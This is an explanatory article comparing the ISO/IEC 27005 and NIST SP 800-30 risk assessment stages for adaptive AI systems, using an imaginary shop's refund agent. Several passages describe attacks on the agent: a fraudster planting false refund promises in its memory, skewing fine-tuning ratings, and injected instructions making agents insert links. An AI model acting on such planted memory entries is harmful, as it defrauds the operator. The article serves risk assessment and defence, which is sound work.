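# Do the risk assessment stages of ISO/IEC 27005 and NIST SP 800-30 work for AI systems that change after deployment?

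## What are the stages of the two frameworks, and what is an adaptive AI system?

Assessing information security risk means working out what could compromise an organisation's information or computer systems, how likely that is, and how much harm it would cause. Organisations do this before they put a system into service and repeat it afterwards, so that someone with the authority can decide whether to run the system, protect it better or shut it down. Two well-known guides divide the work into stages: ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard, and Special Publication 800-30 (SP 800-30), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce.

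An adaptive AI system is one whose behaviour changes after deployment, through retraining, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples), stored memory, new data sources or new tools. This complicates a staged assessment because the system may behave differently a few months after the assessors examine it.

An imaginary online shop runs a customer-service agent, a program that uses a supplier's language model to answer customers. The agent can issue refunds and keeps a memory of earlier conversations. Every month, the shop fine-tunes the model on conversations that customers have rated.

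### Who issues the two documents, and for whom

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 27005 through committees of national standards bodies. Its full title is *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Guidance on managing information security risks*. The current fourth edition, published in October 2022, replaced the 2018 edition. It helps organisations of any type, size or sector meet the risk requirements of ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management systems, which are the policies and routines an organisation uses to keep its information secure. The publisher sells the full text, and the free preview contains the definitions and the overall process (clauses 1 to 5) but little beyond the headings of the later clauses.

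NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), the current SP 800-30, is free and not under copyright in the United States. NIST wrote it for US federal information systems, but it covers national security systems only if the officials responsible for them approve its use. NIST also encourages state, local and tribal governments and private companies to consider it. The intended readers range from heads of agencies to penetration testers. On releasing the guide, NIST (2012) explained that it had developed it in a joint task force with the Defense Department, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, and the committee that sets security policy for national security systems. The guide does not require a particular method, degree of formality or report format.

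Both texts are in force. In June 2026, a standards catalogue listed the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27005 at stage 60.60, the code for a published international standard. The catalogue also lists an ISO/IEC 27005:2024, but this is an identical Slovenian adoption of the 2022 text, not a new edition. NIST's document history for SP 800-30 has a single entry, the final release of 17 September 2012, and NIST still listed the document as final in May 2026. Neither listing shows a revision under way, though this does not rule out early work on one. NIST has been revising related documents, and on 30 June 2026 it finalised a new version of SP 800-18, on risk management plans for systems.

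### The stages of ISO/IEC 27005

The first stage in ISO/IEC 27005 is context establishment. The organisation gathers information about its external context (laws, contracts, dependence on other people's networks) and internal context (governance, culture, staff, data and information flows). For the shop, consumer law and the contract with the model's supplier are external, and the people who can switch the agent off are internal. The organisation also chooses a method and sets its risk criteria, the terms of reference it will use to judge whether a risk matters or is acceptable.

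Risk assessment itself has three parts. In risk identification, assessors find and describe risks, including their sources, events, causes and possible consequences. They also name a risk owner for each, a person or body with the accountability and authority to manage it. In risk analysis, they estimate the consequences and likelihood and combine them into a level of risk. In risk evaluation, they compare that level with the criteria and rank the risks for treatment. AI developers also use "evaluation" to mean running test questions through a model, and calling that "model testing" avoids confusion.

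The next stage is risk treatment. An organisation can avoid a risk by giving up the activity, remove the source of the risk, lower its likelihood, reduce its consequences, share it with another party (through insurance, for example) or make an informed decision to keep it. The shop could stop the agent from issuing refunds, limit the refunds it can issue or insure against fraud. The organisation then determines which controls it needs, checks them against Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 and records the selection in a Statement of Applicability. The risk owners approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment. Because residual risk can include unidentified risks, as ISO/IEC notes, the owners may be accepting more than the risks listed for them.

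Monitoring and review, which ISO/IEC 27005 places in clause 10 among the supporting activities, covers both the risks and the factors that influence them. The process can loop back at two points. If an assessment has not yielded enough information to choose a treatment, the assessors repeat it, perhaps with a different scope or new experts. If treatment leaves an unacceptable residual risk, the organisation tries further treatment or repeats all or part of the assessment.

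From clause 7 onwards, ISO/IEC 27005 describes each activity under the same five headings: input, action, trigger, output and guidance. The trigger is the event that prompts the activity, such as a planned date or a change inside or outside the organisation.

### The steps of SP 800-30

NIST SP 800-39 divides risk management into four components: framing risk, assessing it, responding to it and monitoring it. Its companion document, SP 800-30, breaks the assessing component into four steps: prepare, conduct, communicate and maintain.

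Preparing means establishing the context, and it consists of five tasks:

- Task 1-1: state the purpose, meaning the information that the assessment should produce and the decisions that it should support.
- Task 1-2: set the scope, including the parts of the organisation affected, the technology in question and the period for which the results should hold.
- Task 1-3: write down the assumptions and constraints, among them the level of risk that the organisation tolerates.
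- Task 1-4: choose the sources of information on threats, vulnerabilities and impacts, and on the system itself.
- Task 1-5: choose the risk model (the list of factors to assess and the rules for combining them) and the way of analysing and scoring the factors.

The conducting step has six tasks, and its product is a list of risks in order of level:

- Task 2-1: identify the threat sources and characterise them.
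- Task 2-2: identify the threat events that those sources could bring about, and how relevant each one is.
- Task 2-3: identify vulnerabilities and predisposing conditions.
- Task 2-4: determine how likely the threat events are to result in harm.
- Task 2-5: determine how large the harm would be.
- Task 2-6: determine the risk from likelihood and impact, and state the uncertainty.

NIST expects assessors to move back and forth between these tasks and lets them change the order. A newly found weakness may suggest a threat event nobody had thought of. In the communicating step, the assessors report the results to decision makers (Task 3-1) and share the underlying information with others who need it (Task 3-2). In the maintaining step, they monitor the risk factors (Task 4-1) and update the assessment accordingly (Task 4-2).

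An organisation can carry out the assessment at three levels, which NIST calls tiers: the whole organisation, a business process or a single information system. The agent is a system, but refund handling is a business process that also involves the payment provider and the accounts department. NIST observes that traditional assessments concentrate on the single system and tend to miss risks that come from connections between systems. An assessment of the agent alone could easily miss such risks, because the agent's outputs move money.

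| Activity | ISO/IEC 27005:2022 | SP 800-30 Revision 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the context | Context establishment (clause 6) | Prepare (Tasks 1-1 to 1-5), using the results of risk framing under SP 800-39 |
| Finding risks | Risk identification (7.2), with an owner for each risk | Conduct: threat sources, threat events, vulnerabilities and predisposing conditions (Tasks 2-1 to 2-3) |
| Estimating risks | Risk analysis (7.3) | Conduct: likelihood, impact and risk (Tasks 2-4 to 2-6) |
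| Judging risks | Risk evaluation against the risk criteria (7.4) | Ordering by level of risk (Task 2-6); no separate evaluation stage |
| Acting on risks | Risk treatment and acceptance of residual risk (clause 8) | Left to SP 800-39, as "responding to risk" |
| Reporting | Communication and consultation (10.3) | Communicate (Tasks 3-1 and 3-2) |
| Keeping current | Monitoring and review (10.5) | Maintain (Tasks 4-1 and 4-2) |

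The stages correspond closely. NIST intended the concepts in SP 800-30 to agree with those in the ISO and IEC standards, so that organisations subject to both would not have to do the work twice. The two frameworks differ mainly in the middle rows. ISO/IEC 27005 covers estimating a risk, judging it, choosing controls and obtaining the owner's signature. SP 800-30 ends with a ranked list of risks and the uncertainties in it, and SP 800-39 covers the decision about what to do with that list. An organisation that wants to know how long its acceptance of a risk remains valid will therefore have to look beyond SP 800-30.

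### The risk factors and how they connect

In NIST's generic risk model, a threat source initiates a threat event, which exploits a vulnerability and causes an adverse impact. A threat source is anyone or anything that can cause harm, such as an attacker, an employee who makes a mistake, failing equipment or software, or a flood. The threat event is the occurrence that causes the harm. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, its security procedures or controls, or its implementation.

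For example, a fraudster (the threat source) tells the shop's agent over several conversations that the shop has promised him refunds without returns (the threat event). The program writes this into its memory, where nothing distinguishes a customer's claim from the shop's policy (the vulnerability). The model uses the entry in later conversations, and the shop pays refunds it does not owe (the impact).

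Predisposing conditions and security controls also affect the chain. A predisposing condition is a standing feature of a system or organisation that raises or lowers the chance that a threat event, once under way, does harm. NIST's examples are a building in a flood-prone region and a computer with no network connection. The agent's direct access to refunds is a predisposing condition that raises the chance of harm. Security controls, such as a cap on refunds per customer, are meant to prevent or limit harm. NIST warns that controls can lose effectiveness over time and that new vulnerabilities can emerge as technologies, threats and business functions change.

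One event can have several sources. An honest customer who has misunderstood the returns policy might put the same false entry into the agent's memory as the fraudster did. NIST has assessors characterise an adversary by capability, intent and targeting, and an accident by the range of its possible effects. A source may also cause many events, and an event may exploit many vulnerabilities, so pairing each threat with a single vulnerability soon becomes unmanageable. NIST suggests using threat scenarios instead, which are chronological sequences of events that end in harm.

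Likelihood has two components: how likely the event is to happen (or an adversary to start it), and how likely it is to do harm if it happens. NIST lets each organisation choose how to combine them, and its suggested options include the higher value, the lower value and a weighted average. The choice can change the likelihood rating. Suppose the shop scores the fraudster's attempt at 80 out of 100 for initiation and 30 for resulting harm. Taking the higher value gives 80, taking the lower gives 30, and an equally weighted average gives 55. On NIST's illustrative five-band scale, 80 falls in the second-highest band, while 30 and 55 fall in the middle band.

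Impact is the magnitude of the harm, which may fall on the organisation, individuals, other organisations or the country. Risk is a function of likelihood and impact. Its level does not usually exceed the level of impact, since likelihood can only lower it, but NIST recognises an exception where moderate harms accumulate. For example, if a system issues ten thousand wrongful refunds of twenty pounds, each trivial on its own, NIST allows assessors to define the whole series as the threat event and score the cumulative harm.

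ISO/IEC 27005 uses similar terms with broader meanings. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and it uses "risk source" where NIST uses "threat source" and "consequence" where NIST uses "impact". Its definitions have no equivalent of NIST's "predisposing condition", so an assessor working from them would have to record the agent's access to refunds as part of the internal context or of a risk scenario.

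### Starting from assets or from events

Two assessors can use the same factors and find different risks, depending on where they begin. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27005 introduced a distinction between asset-based and event-based approaches to identifying risks. In the asset-based approach, the assessor starts with an inventory of what the organisation has to protect, then identifies which threats could exploit each item's vulnerabilities. For the agent, the inventory would include the customer database, the memory store, the rated conversations, the fine-tuned model and the connection to the refund system. The work is detailed and easy to check for completeness against the inventory, but it depends on the inventory being right.

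The event-based approach starts with sources and what they might want or cause, then traces the sequence of events that leads to an unwanted consequence. ISO/IEC calls this sequence a risk scenario. The shop's assessors would start with the fraudster who wants money and ask whether he could get it through the memory, through the ratings used in the monthly fine-tuning, or by persuading the agent in a single conversation. This approach doesn't require a complete inventory of assets and can follow a route that crosses several of them, but it misses scenarios that start with a source nobody thought of.

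NIST instead describes three orientations. A threat-oriented analysis resembles the event-based approach. An asset/impact-oriented analysis starts from critical assets and feared consequences and works back to the events that could produce them, and a vulnerability-oriented analysis starts from known weaknesses or predisposing conditions. NIST cautions that the starting point can bias the result and miss some risks, and that adding a second orientation can improve the analysis. This advice takes more work to follow when the asset inventory and the weaknesses both change between assessments.

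### How AI systems change after deployment

An AI system can change in several ways, which differ in who makes the change, whether it happens on a specific date, and whether anyone can test the result before it reaches customers.

In online learning, the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training, keep changing while the system is in service, with each new example or small batch of examples. A spam filter does this if it adjusts itself whenever a user marks a message as junk. Changes take effect without a release, so there is no natural point at which someone could hold back a new version unless the operator freezes copies for testing. The shop's agent does not use online learning.

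The shop uses periodic fine-tuning. As with periodic retraining, in which developers train the model again on updated data, each change arrives as a distinct version on a known date. The shop gets twelve versions a year and can test each one before deploying it. It has less control over what changes, because the training data comes from conversations that customers have rated, so customers, including the fraudster, influence the next version.

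A supplier may also replace or adjust the model behind its interface while the shop's own code doesn't change. If the supplier gives notice, this resembles an ordinary software update. Otherwise it is a silent update, which the shop may discover only by noticing that the answers have changed. The shop's assessors then have no date for the change and no description of it.

Stored memory and retrieved documents can change a system's behaviour from one conversation to the next without changing the model's parameters. Before the model produces an answer, the program looks up notes from earlier conversations, or pages from a document collection, and adds them to the model's input. Two customers who ask the same question at the same time may in effect be dealing with different systems, because the memory holds different notes about them. An employee who edits the page on returns changes the agent's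 answers at once, and may well not think of the edit as a change to an AI system.

New tools and permissions extend what the model's output can do, even if its parameters and memory stay the same. If the shop lets the agent change delivery addresses, an error that previously would have produced only a wrong sentence can send a parcel to the wrong address. In terms of the risk model, a new tool raises the possible impact and often adds vulnerabilities.

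These changes can also do more harm together than separately. A false address in an agent's memory does little harm until the agent gains a tool for redirecting parcels, and an assessor who reviews the memory in March and the tool in June may approve both. NIST notes that attackers can reach some vulnerabilities only after exploiting others, so it prefers analyzing a set of vulnerabilities together to reviewing each one alone.

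A fixed model in a changing environment differs from an adaptive system. Let *f* be the rule by which a system turns an input *x* into an output, and let *y* be the right output. A fixed model's *f* stays the same after deployment, but the mix of inputs, *P*(*x*), or the relation between inputs and right outputs, *P*(*y* | *x*), may change. Either change is called drift. Suppose the shop shortens its returns period from thirty days to fourteen, and a fixed agent with no memory or document collection still says thirty. Its answer is now wrong even though the agent hasn't changed. In an adaptive system, *f* itself changes over time, and drift can also occur.

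Evaluators can tell the cases apart by replaying saved test conversations under the original settings. The comparison needs many runs because language models usually pick their words partly at random. If the pattern of answers has changed, the system has adapted. Otherwise, the model is fixed, and any loss of quality comes from the environment. The replay has to include the current memory and tools, since testing the model alone would miss changes in either.

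### Two tests of transfer

A stage of ISO/IEC 27005 or SP 800-30 works for adaptive AI systems if assessors can carry out its instructions on such a system and the result stays valid long enough for the decision it supports.

A stage should not have to meet a higher standard for AI than for other technology. NIST cautions that even for ordinary systems, risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement", so rough estimates do not make a stage fail. A stage fails if the assessors cannot produce the kind of output it calls for. This could happen at Task 1-4, for instance, if the supplier will not describe the model and the shop has no other source for the description.

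How long an assessment stays valid depends on the decision it supports as much as on the system. Suppose the assessors list the agent's vulnerabilities thoroughly in the first week of January. That list may be good enough for deciding whether to leave refunds switched on over the coming weekend. If the manager uses it to authorise the agent for a year, the agent will go through twelve rounds of fine-tuning and add an unknown number of memory entries before the year ends. NIST addresses this in general terms by having organisations decide in advance how long an assessment may inform decisions.

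A result can do well on one test and badly on the other. The January list passes the test of feasibility but, for the yearly decision, probably fails the test of duration. The largest loss that the agent could cause through refunds may be hard to work out at first, because that requires knowing the payment system and every permission involved. But if the shop enforces a fixed daily limit in the payment system, outside the model, the figure will stay valid however much the model is fine-tuned, until somebody changes the limit.

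## Do the frameworks assume that the system stays the same?

ISO/IEC 27005 and SP 800-30 both tell organisations to keep their risk assessments up to date. Critics often describe traditional risk assessment as static, with assessors examining a system once, filing a report and never revising it, but this description does not fit either framework. A one-time assessment would be little use for the shop's agent, which gets a new version of its model every month. The frameworks do make a narrower assumption about how systems change, which does not hold for some AI systems.

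### Time limits and maintenance in SP 800-30

NIST writes that risk assessments are "not simply one-time activities" and that the validity of any assessment is "bounded in time", because business functions, systems, threats and operating environments tend to change. Organisations should therefore repeat assessments throughout a system's life, as often as their purpose requires.

In Task 1-2, the organisation sets the effectiveness time frame, which is how long the results may legitimately inform decisions, and decides which conditions would make them lapse sooner. An assessment that supports a policy for the whole organisation has to hold for a long time because policies change slowly. In NIST's contrasting example, an assessment supports the choice of a compensating control, a safeguard used in place of a recommended one, and may hold only until the next release of the product that provides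 the safeguard. The shop's monthly fine-tune is also a release, so by the same reasoning a finding about the model's behaviour might last a month.

Assessors also have to consider the age of their data. If they finish a report in March using conversations recorded in December, the evidence is already three model versions old. NIST's sample report includes the period for which the assessment is valid, so a manager can check whether it has expired.

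The "maintain" step keeps the assessment current. NIST calls for this step and for continuous monitoring because controls can weaken and new vulnerabilities can emerge. In Task 4-1, the organisation chooses the most important risk factors and keeps monitoring them. The shop might track the value of refunds, the memory entries that mention refunds, and new kinds of fraud that other retailers report.

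In Task 4-2, assessors update the assessment with what the monitoring has found. The organisation decides how often to do this and in what circumstances. After a "significant change", which each organisation defines for itself, the assessors revisit the purpose, scope and assumptions and decide whether to repeat every task. Otherwise they reassess only the factors that have changed. If the shop let its agent pay compensation as well as refunds, it would probably repeat the whole assessment. After a routine fine-tune, it might reassess only vulnerabilities and likelihoods.

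### Cycles and triggers in ISO/IEC 27005

ISO/IEC also advises organisations to update their risk assessments and treatments regularly and in response to changes. It divides this work into two cycles. The strategic cycle covers changes in the organisation's overall context, such as new business assets or new sources of threat. It runs at longer intervals or after major changes, and can lead to entirely new assessments. In the shorter operational cycle, assessors use new information or changed criteria to review existing risk scenarios and their treatments.

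The shop's strategic cycle might be a yearly review, held sooner if the shop started selling in another country. Its operational cycle might be a monthly review of the scenario in which a fraudster gets refunds through the agent's memory.

Among ISO/IEC's triggers, a planned date has an advantage for adaptive systems, because the review takes place even if nobody has noticed a change.

The process can loop back at the two risk decision points, but these do less to keep an assessment current than the cycles and triggers, which prompt later updates. People go back because their work is incomplete or the treatment is too weak, and neither decision point involves checking whether the system has changed since they examined it. ISO/IEC defines retaining a risk as "temporary acceptance", though how long an acceptance should last is a separate problem.

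### The charge that assessment is static

According to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, organisations often assess an algorithm at one point in development, for a few ethical principles such as privacy or fairness, and don't reassess it. CSIRO's *Extensible, Adaptive and Dynamic RAI Risk Assessment*, an entry in a catalogue of responsible AI ("RAI") practices, calls this approach "done-once-and-forget" and describes it as inadequate for AI systems that keep learning. It recommends continuous assessment and mitigation.

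This criticism is about how assessments are done in practice, mainly ethics assessments. The entry does not name ISO/IEC 27005 or SP 800-30, but their publishers also produced two of its examples of the recommended approach: ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

*Cases of dynamic risk management in cybersecurity* (Georgousis and Stoitsis, 2025), a literature review, criticizes the frameworks more directly. It describes most traditional frameworks as static, relying on an earlier survey of six, including SP 800-30 and ISO/IEC 27005. But the survey covered the 2008 edition of ISO/IEC 27005, which is long out of date. The survey also grouped the original SP 800-30, *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002), with Revision 1, even though NIST withdrew the original in September 2012 and Revision 1 supersedes all of it.

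Georgousis and Stoitsis use "static" to mean that the frameworks don't include methods for collecting data and predicting threats in real time. That description fits SP 800-30, which tells organisations to monitor risk factors but supplies no software or statistical model for doing so. But this doesn't mean that the guide treats an assessment as permanent. A shop could satisfy the "maintain" step by updating its assessment by hand every Monday, without any real-time system.

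Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, argue that AI risk is a changing quantity and propose a statistical model that continually re-estimates it from a system's interactions with its surroundings. They acknowledge that NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 23894 already treat risk management as ongoing, but object that these are procedures for organisations, with no method for inferring risk from the system's observed behaviour.

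*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that continuous rather than periodic assessment is probably already warranted for developers of the most capable models, given how quickly those models improve. It proposes stationing outside evaluators with the developer, much as the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant. It also acknowledges the demands on staff and security, and the danger that evaluators who stay too long lose their independence. According to the paper, periodic reviews could be enough where systems change slowly and the reviews give comparable assurance, but such cases would probably be uncommon among these developers. For a shop with a refund agent, a resident inspector would probably cost more than the losses from refund fraud.

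*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) raises a deeper objection, that modelling modern AI is like modelling a control system whose logic "could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". Engineers assess an ordinary control system by tracing how each component's failure could lead to an accident. If the logic can change while the system runs, the assessment may describe a design that no longer exists. Updating the assessment more often would help only if the updates kept pace with the changes.

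The comparison fits some AI systems better than others. The parameters of the shop's model change only during fine-tuning, but its memory changes during operation. If a model used online learning, its parameters would also change during operation.

### What is known about practice

A framework can call for updates that an organisation never carries out. For example, an organisation can follow SP 800-30 for its first assessment, file the report and never reach Task 4-1. Its manager would then be relying on an old report, even though the guide was not at fault.

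There is little evidence on how often this happens. CSIRO gives no figures for its claim. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is based on a literature review of 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other practitioners. The review was designed to find responsible AI solutions, not to count how often organisations reassess their systems. Georgousis and Stoitsis also looked for proposed methods, selecting 52 papers from 140. Both reviews show that many researchers believe there is a problem, but neither measures how common it is.

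Assessment reports could provide better evidence. NIST's sample report includes the date, whether the assessment is a first or a later one, what prompted any update and how long the results are valid. With a few hundred such reports, an auditor could calculate the share of systems operating with expired assessments and see whether updates followed changes to the systems or only a fixed schedule. Until someone does this for AI systems, the claim that organizations neglect to update their assessments is plausible, but we don't know how often it is true.

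It is plausible partly because both frameworks leave much to the organisation. The shop chooses its own effectiveness time frame and definition of a significant change. If it chose three years and counted only a change of supplier as significant, it could retrain the agent thirty-six times and still regard the original assessment as current.

### The assumption of discrete change

The frameworks still work most easily when changes are discrete, noticeable events and the system stays the same between them. In the compensating-control example, the old result stops being valid when a new product version is released, which makes sense if the product stays the same until then. NIST also describes assessment results as covering the risk of "operating the systems as evaluated", so the results apply only while the system resembles the one the assessors saw.

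Both publishers consider gradual change. Controls can weaken slowly, and regular reviews will catch some changes that happen without a noticeable event. But people still rely on each review's result until the next review.

A little notation shows when this is safe. Banerjee and Raju define AI risk as expected harm:

*R* = Σ *L*(ω) *p*(ω)

Here ω is a possible outcome, *L*(ω) is the amount of harm it does and *p*(ω) is its probability. The probabilities depend on the system and its surroundings, so *R* can change whenever either does. Let *R*(*t*) be the risk at time *t*. An organisation that assesses the risk at time *t*₀ and relies on the result until *t*₁ assumes that *R*(*t*) stays close enough to *R*(*t*₀) throughout that period that its decision would not change.

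Suppose the shop expects to lose £2,000 a month to wrongful refunds and will tolerate £3,000. If the agent's growing memory adds £100 to the expected monthly loss each month, the loss reaches the limit after ten months, so a review every six months is frequent enough. But if one false memory entry adds £1,500 at once, the expected loss rises to £3,500 and the assessment no longer holds from that day. Scheduled reviews can therefore handle gradual change, provided someone can set an upper limit on how fast the risk rises.

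The kinds of change to an AI system differ in how well they fit the assumption:

| Change | Does an event mark it? | Does this part hold still between events? | Possible prompt for an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled fine-tune | Yes, the release of a version | Yes | Each release |
| New tool or permission | Yes | Yes | The request to add it |
| Supplier's update, with notice | Yes | Yes | The supplier's notice |
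| Supplier's silent update | Yes, but the shop may not notice | Yes | A difference in replayed test conversations |
| Memory that grows with each conversation | Many small events, few of them noticeable | No | A date or limit the shop chooses |
| Online learning | Many small events, few of them noticeable | No | A frozen copy taken at intervals |

The scheduled fine-tune fits the frameworks well, and if a new version misbehaves, the shop can go back to the old one. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) calls for continuous tracking of risk, but in practice it compares one version of an agent with the next. It reports results from a small set of attacks meant to make an agent insert links or irrelevant text into its output, run before and after adding an instruction against this. The average risk score fell by about half. The paper describes this result as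 preliminary and does not measure whether the instruction made the agent less useful. The comparison was possible because the change happened at a definite point, so the agent could be tested before and after it.

Tests that support decisions about AI often rest on the same assumption. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a diagram in which risk assessment leads to test runs, and then to decisions such as deploying an agent or reducing its autonomy. The test runs keep the model, prompt and tools fixed, which makes the results comparable, but the decision applies to an agent that will keep accumulating notes after deployment.

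Memory fits the assumption badly. Each new entry is technically an event that the software can timestamp. But if the shop's agent holds 2,000 conversations a day and saves one note from each, its memory will change about 60,000 times between monthly fine-tunes. Nobody can reassess the agent after every note, and hardly any note would count as a significant change by itself. The few that matter, such as the fraudster's claim that the shop has promised him refunds, look much like the rest.

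One answer is to create the missing events. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring, periodic re-testing and configuration control (recording the exact version in use and controlling changes to it), both for systems that learn continuously and for those that developers retrain periodically. The shop could copy the agent's memory every Sunday and test the agent with that copy, so that the system being tested stays the same throughout the test.

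*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) uses this technique to study safety as memory grows. For agents that keep their memory in plain text files, the researchers built a history of harmless, unrelated interactions with software developers. They saved the memory when it was empty and at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process), and tested the agents with 20 realistic requests. Because the added material was harmless, the design can test whether memory causes safety failures even when no attacker has planted anything in it.

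Snapshots make accumulated change easier to assess, but the live system keeps changing between them. A test at 20,000 tokens doesn't establish what happens at 40,000, and two memories of the same size can contain very different notes. The fraudster could also plant his claim on Monday and collect his refunds before the shop takes its snapshot on Sunday. Monitoring might cover the time between snapshots if it detects harmful changes quickly enough.

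### Why the bare process transfers so easily

Despite these difficulties, organisations can easily claim to apply SP 800-30 to AI because the guide is flexible. NIST names common risk factors but prescribes no formula for combining them. It expects each organisation or community to define its own risk model, and allows other procedures if they serve the same purpose.

Almost any repeated discussion of risk can therefore count as the process. If the shop's staff met once a month, listed what might go wrong, ranked the items from low to high and recorded the date of the next meeting, they would have prepared, conducted, communicated and maintained an assessment. This process transfers to the agent because it would transfer to almost anything, so claiming that it transfers means little unless its outputs pass the tests of feasibility and duration.

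NIST gives good reasons for the flexibility. It argues that no single risk model could suit every organisation, and that an early assessment, when little is known about a system, may need only a few factors and rough categories. Such a simple assessment suits a new AI agent with no history of incidents.

But an adaptive system also needs assessments that people can compare over time. NIST uses the term "repeatability" to mean that an organisation can repeat an assessment consistently later and identify trends. To make this easier, it asks organisations to state their risk model and explain the values they assign. Suppose the fraudster's attempt still scores 80 for initiation and 30 for resulting harm. If January's assessor takes the lower score as the overall likelihood and February's takes the higher, the rating rises from 30 to 80 although neither the agent nor the fraudster has changed.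 The shop can avoid this by fixing its scales and combining rule before the first assessment, and recording any later change to them separately from changes to the agent.

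## Can scope and risk criteria be set for a system whose uses change?

Context establishment comes before any scoring and should settle the purpose of the assessment, the system's boundary, its assets, its stakeholders, the owner of each risk, the assumptions and the risk criteria. Any of these can become outdated as an adaptive system changes.

The purpose of an assessment is easiest to set if it names a decision. Assessors can answer "May the agent issue refunds of up to £50 without an employee's approval until 30 June?", and a manager can act on the answer. Nobody can answer "Is the agent safe?", even though that question would apply to every future version. For later changes, NIST allows a targeted assessment, which is a narrow assessment of one question, such as what risk a new connection would bring. The shop can therefore assess a new tool without starting again, provided the assessors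 also consider how the tool combines with what the agent already has.

### Uses that nobody listed

Unlike a conventional refund program, which does one job, a language model will attempt almost any request that a customer can put into words. Its uses can therefore change even if the shop that installed it changes nothing. For example, a shop may install an agent to handle orders, deliveries and returns, but customers may soon ask it whether a snack is safe for a child with a nut allergy, or what their rights are under consumer law.

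NIST lets the scope include functions that the organisation "might use under specific operational conditions" as well as those it uses now. This suits a backup data centre, because someone can describe the emergency in which staff would switch to it. It works less well for an AI system that takes typed requests from customers, because no one can list everything they might type.

The agent may still answer the allergy question, and the parent may believe the answer, even if the scope follows the usual approach of listing the permitted uses and excluding everything else. That list is short, and fine-tuning doesn't change it. The shop could also tell the model to refuse such questions, but refusing is a learned behaviour that the next fine-tune might weaken. Fine-tuning wouldn't affect a separate filter that passes these questions to an employee, though the filter would miss some.

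The shop therefore needs to check how customers actually use the agent. Suppose an employee reads *n* randomly chosen conversations and finds none outside the list. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 then gives *p*, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of out-of-scope conversations. For 500 conversations, *p* is about 0.6%. At 60,000 conversations a month, up to about 360 could still be out of scope, so the check can show that unlisted uses are rare but can't rule them out.

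### A boundary that moves with each permission

NIST defines an information system as a "discrete set of information resources" organised to handle information. For a single system, the scope can follow the authorisation boundary, which encloses the components that an official approves to operate together. This boundary is harder to draw around the shop's agent than around a server, because each new tool, credential or data source moves it.

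One way to find the boundary is to draw an arrow from one system to another whenever the first can change the second or make it act. The agent's reach is every system that the arrows lead to from the agent, directly or through other systems. At first, the arrows lead from the agent to its memory and to the refund service, and from the refund service to the shop's bank account. Then a developer lets the agent edit order records. This adds only one arrow from the agent but three systems to its reach, because the warehouse software ships whatever the order records specify and the courier delivers whatever the warehouse sends.

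Customers can also influence the agent through its memory and their ratings, and employees can influence it through the returns page. If the shop connects the agent to its product reviews, every reviewer can put text in front of the model. A boundary that covers only what the agent can change would leave these people out.

Credentials can give an agent more reach than its list of tools suggests. If the refund tool runs under an account that can also edit customers' bank details, those details are within reach even though no tool is meant to access them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes identities, access grants and tokens as "the layer through which a deployed agent actually acts". He recommends giving each agent its own narrow, short-lived credential that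 the organisation can revoke. His company sells security services, but the advice follows from the fact that the receiving system checks the credential, not the agent's instructions.

Recent US guidance also depends on someone having defined the agent's task. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines an incident partly by the task scope the operator intended. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them.

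The same boundary matters when something goes wrong. ExecutiveGov, a news site, reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 doubted whether isolating one computer would contain an agent with access to many connected services. They discussed basing containment on the agent's authorisations instead. The shop would need to know which accounts and tokens to cancel, which a boundary drawn by permissions would already list.

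Assessors still have to decide how far to follow a system's connections. NIST SP 800-30 lets them assess a system in its architectural context, including weaknesses in controls it inherits from elsewhere, or assess the system alone. Assessing a refund agent alone would leave out most of its risk. A workable compromise is to include everything the agent can change without a person's approval, then record the next system along each route as an interface with its own owner.

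### Assets in several hands

An inventory for a conventional program lists software, hardware and data. The agent's inventory also has to cover the things that determine its behaviour, some of which the shop doesn't hold. A typical arrangement might look like this:

| Asset | Who holds it | What changes it | What the shop can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model weights (its parameters) | Supplier | Supplier's updates | Model name and version, if the supplier gives one |
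| Fine-tuned weights | Supplier, on the shop's behalf | Monthly fine-tune | Date, training set and test results |
| Rated conversations | Shop | Customers | Source, date and any filtering |
| Prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Shop | Employees | Full text and history |
| Memory | Shop or a storage provider | Every conversation | Who can write to it, its size and saved copies |
| Credentials and tools | Shop, payment provider | Administrators | Owner, permissions and expiry date |

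In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary NIST draft, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) suggest that organisations using AI for cyber defence include models, programming interfaces, keys, agents and data in their inventories, with "their integrations and permissions". For securing AI systems, which is closer to the shop's position, they consider standard practice sufficient for software inventories. But they give data inventories a higher priority there, and ask organisations to record where their training data came from and how they altered it, because an unexplained change may be a sign of poisoning (planting harmful training examples).

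For the shop, this means recording which conversations went into each fine-tune. If it later identifies the fraudster's account, it can find the versions that his ratings influenced. Without the record, it would have to suspect every version since he became a customer.

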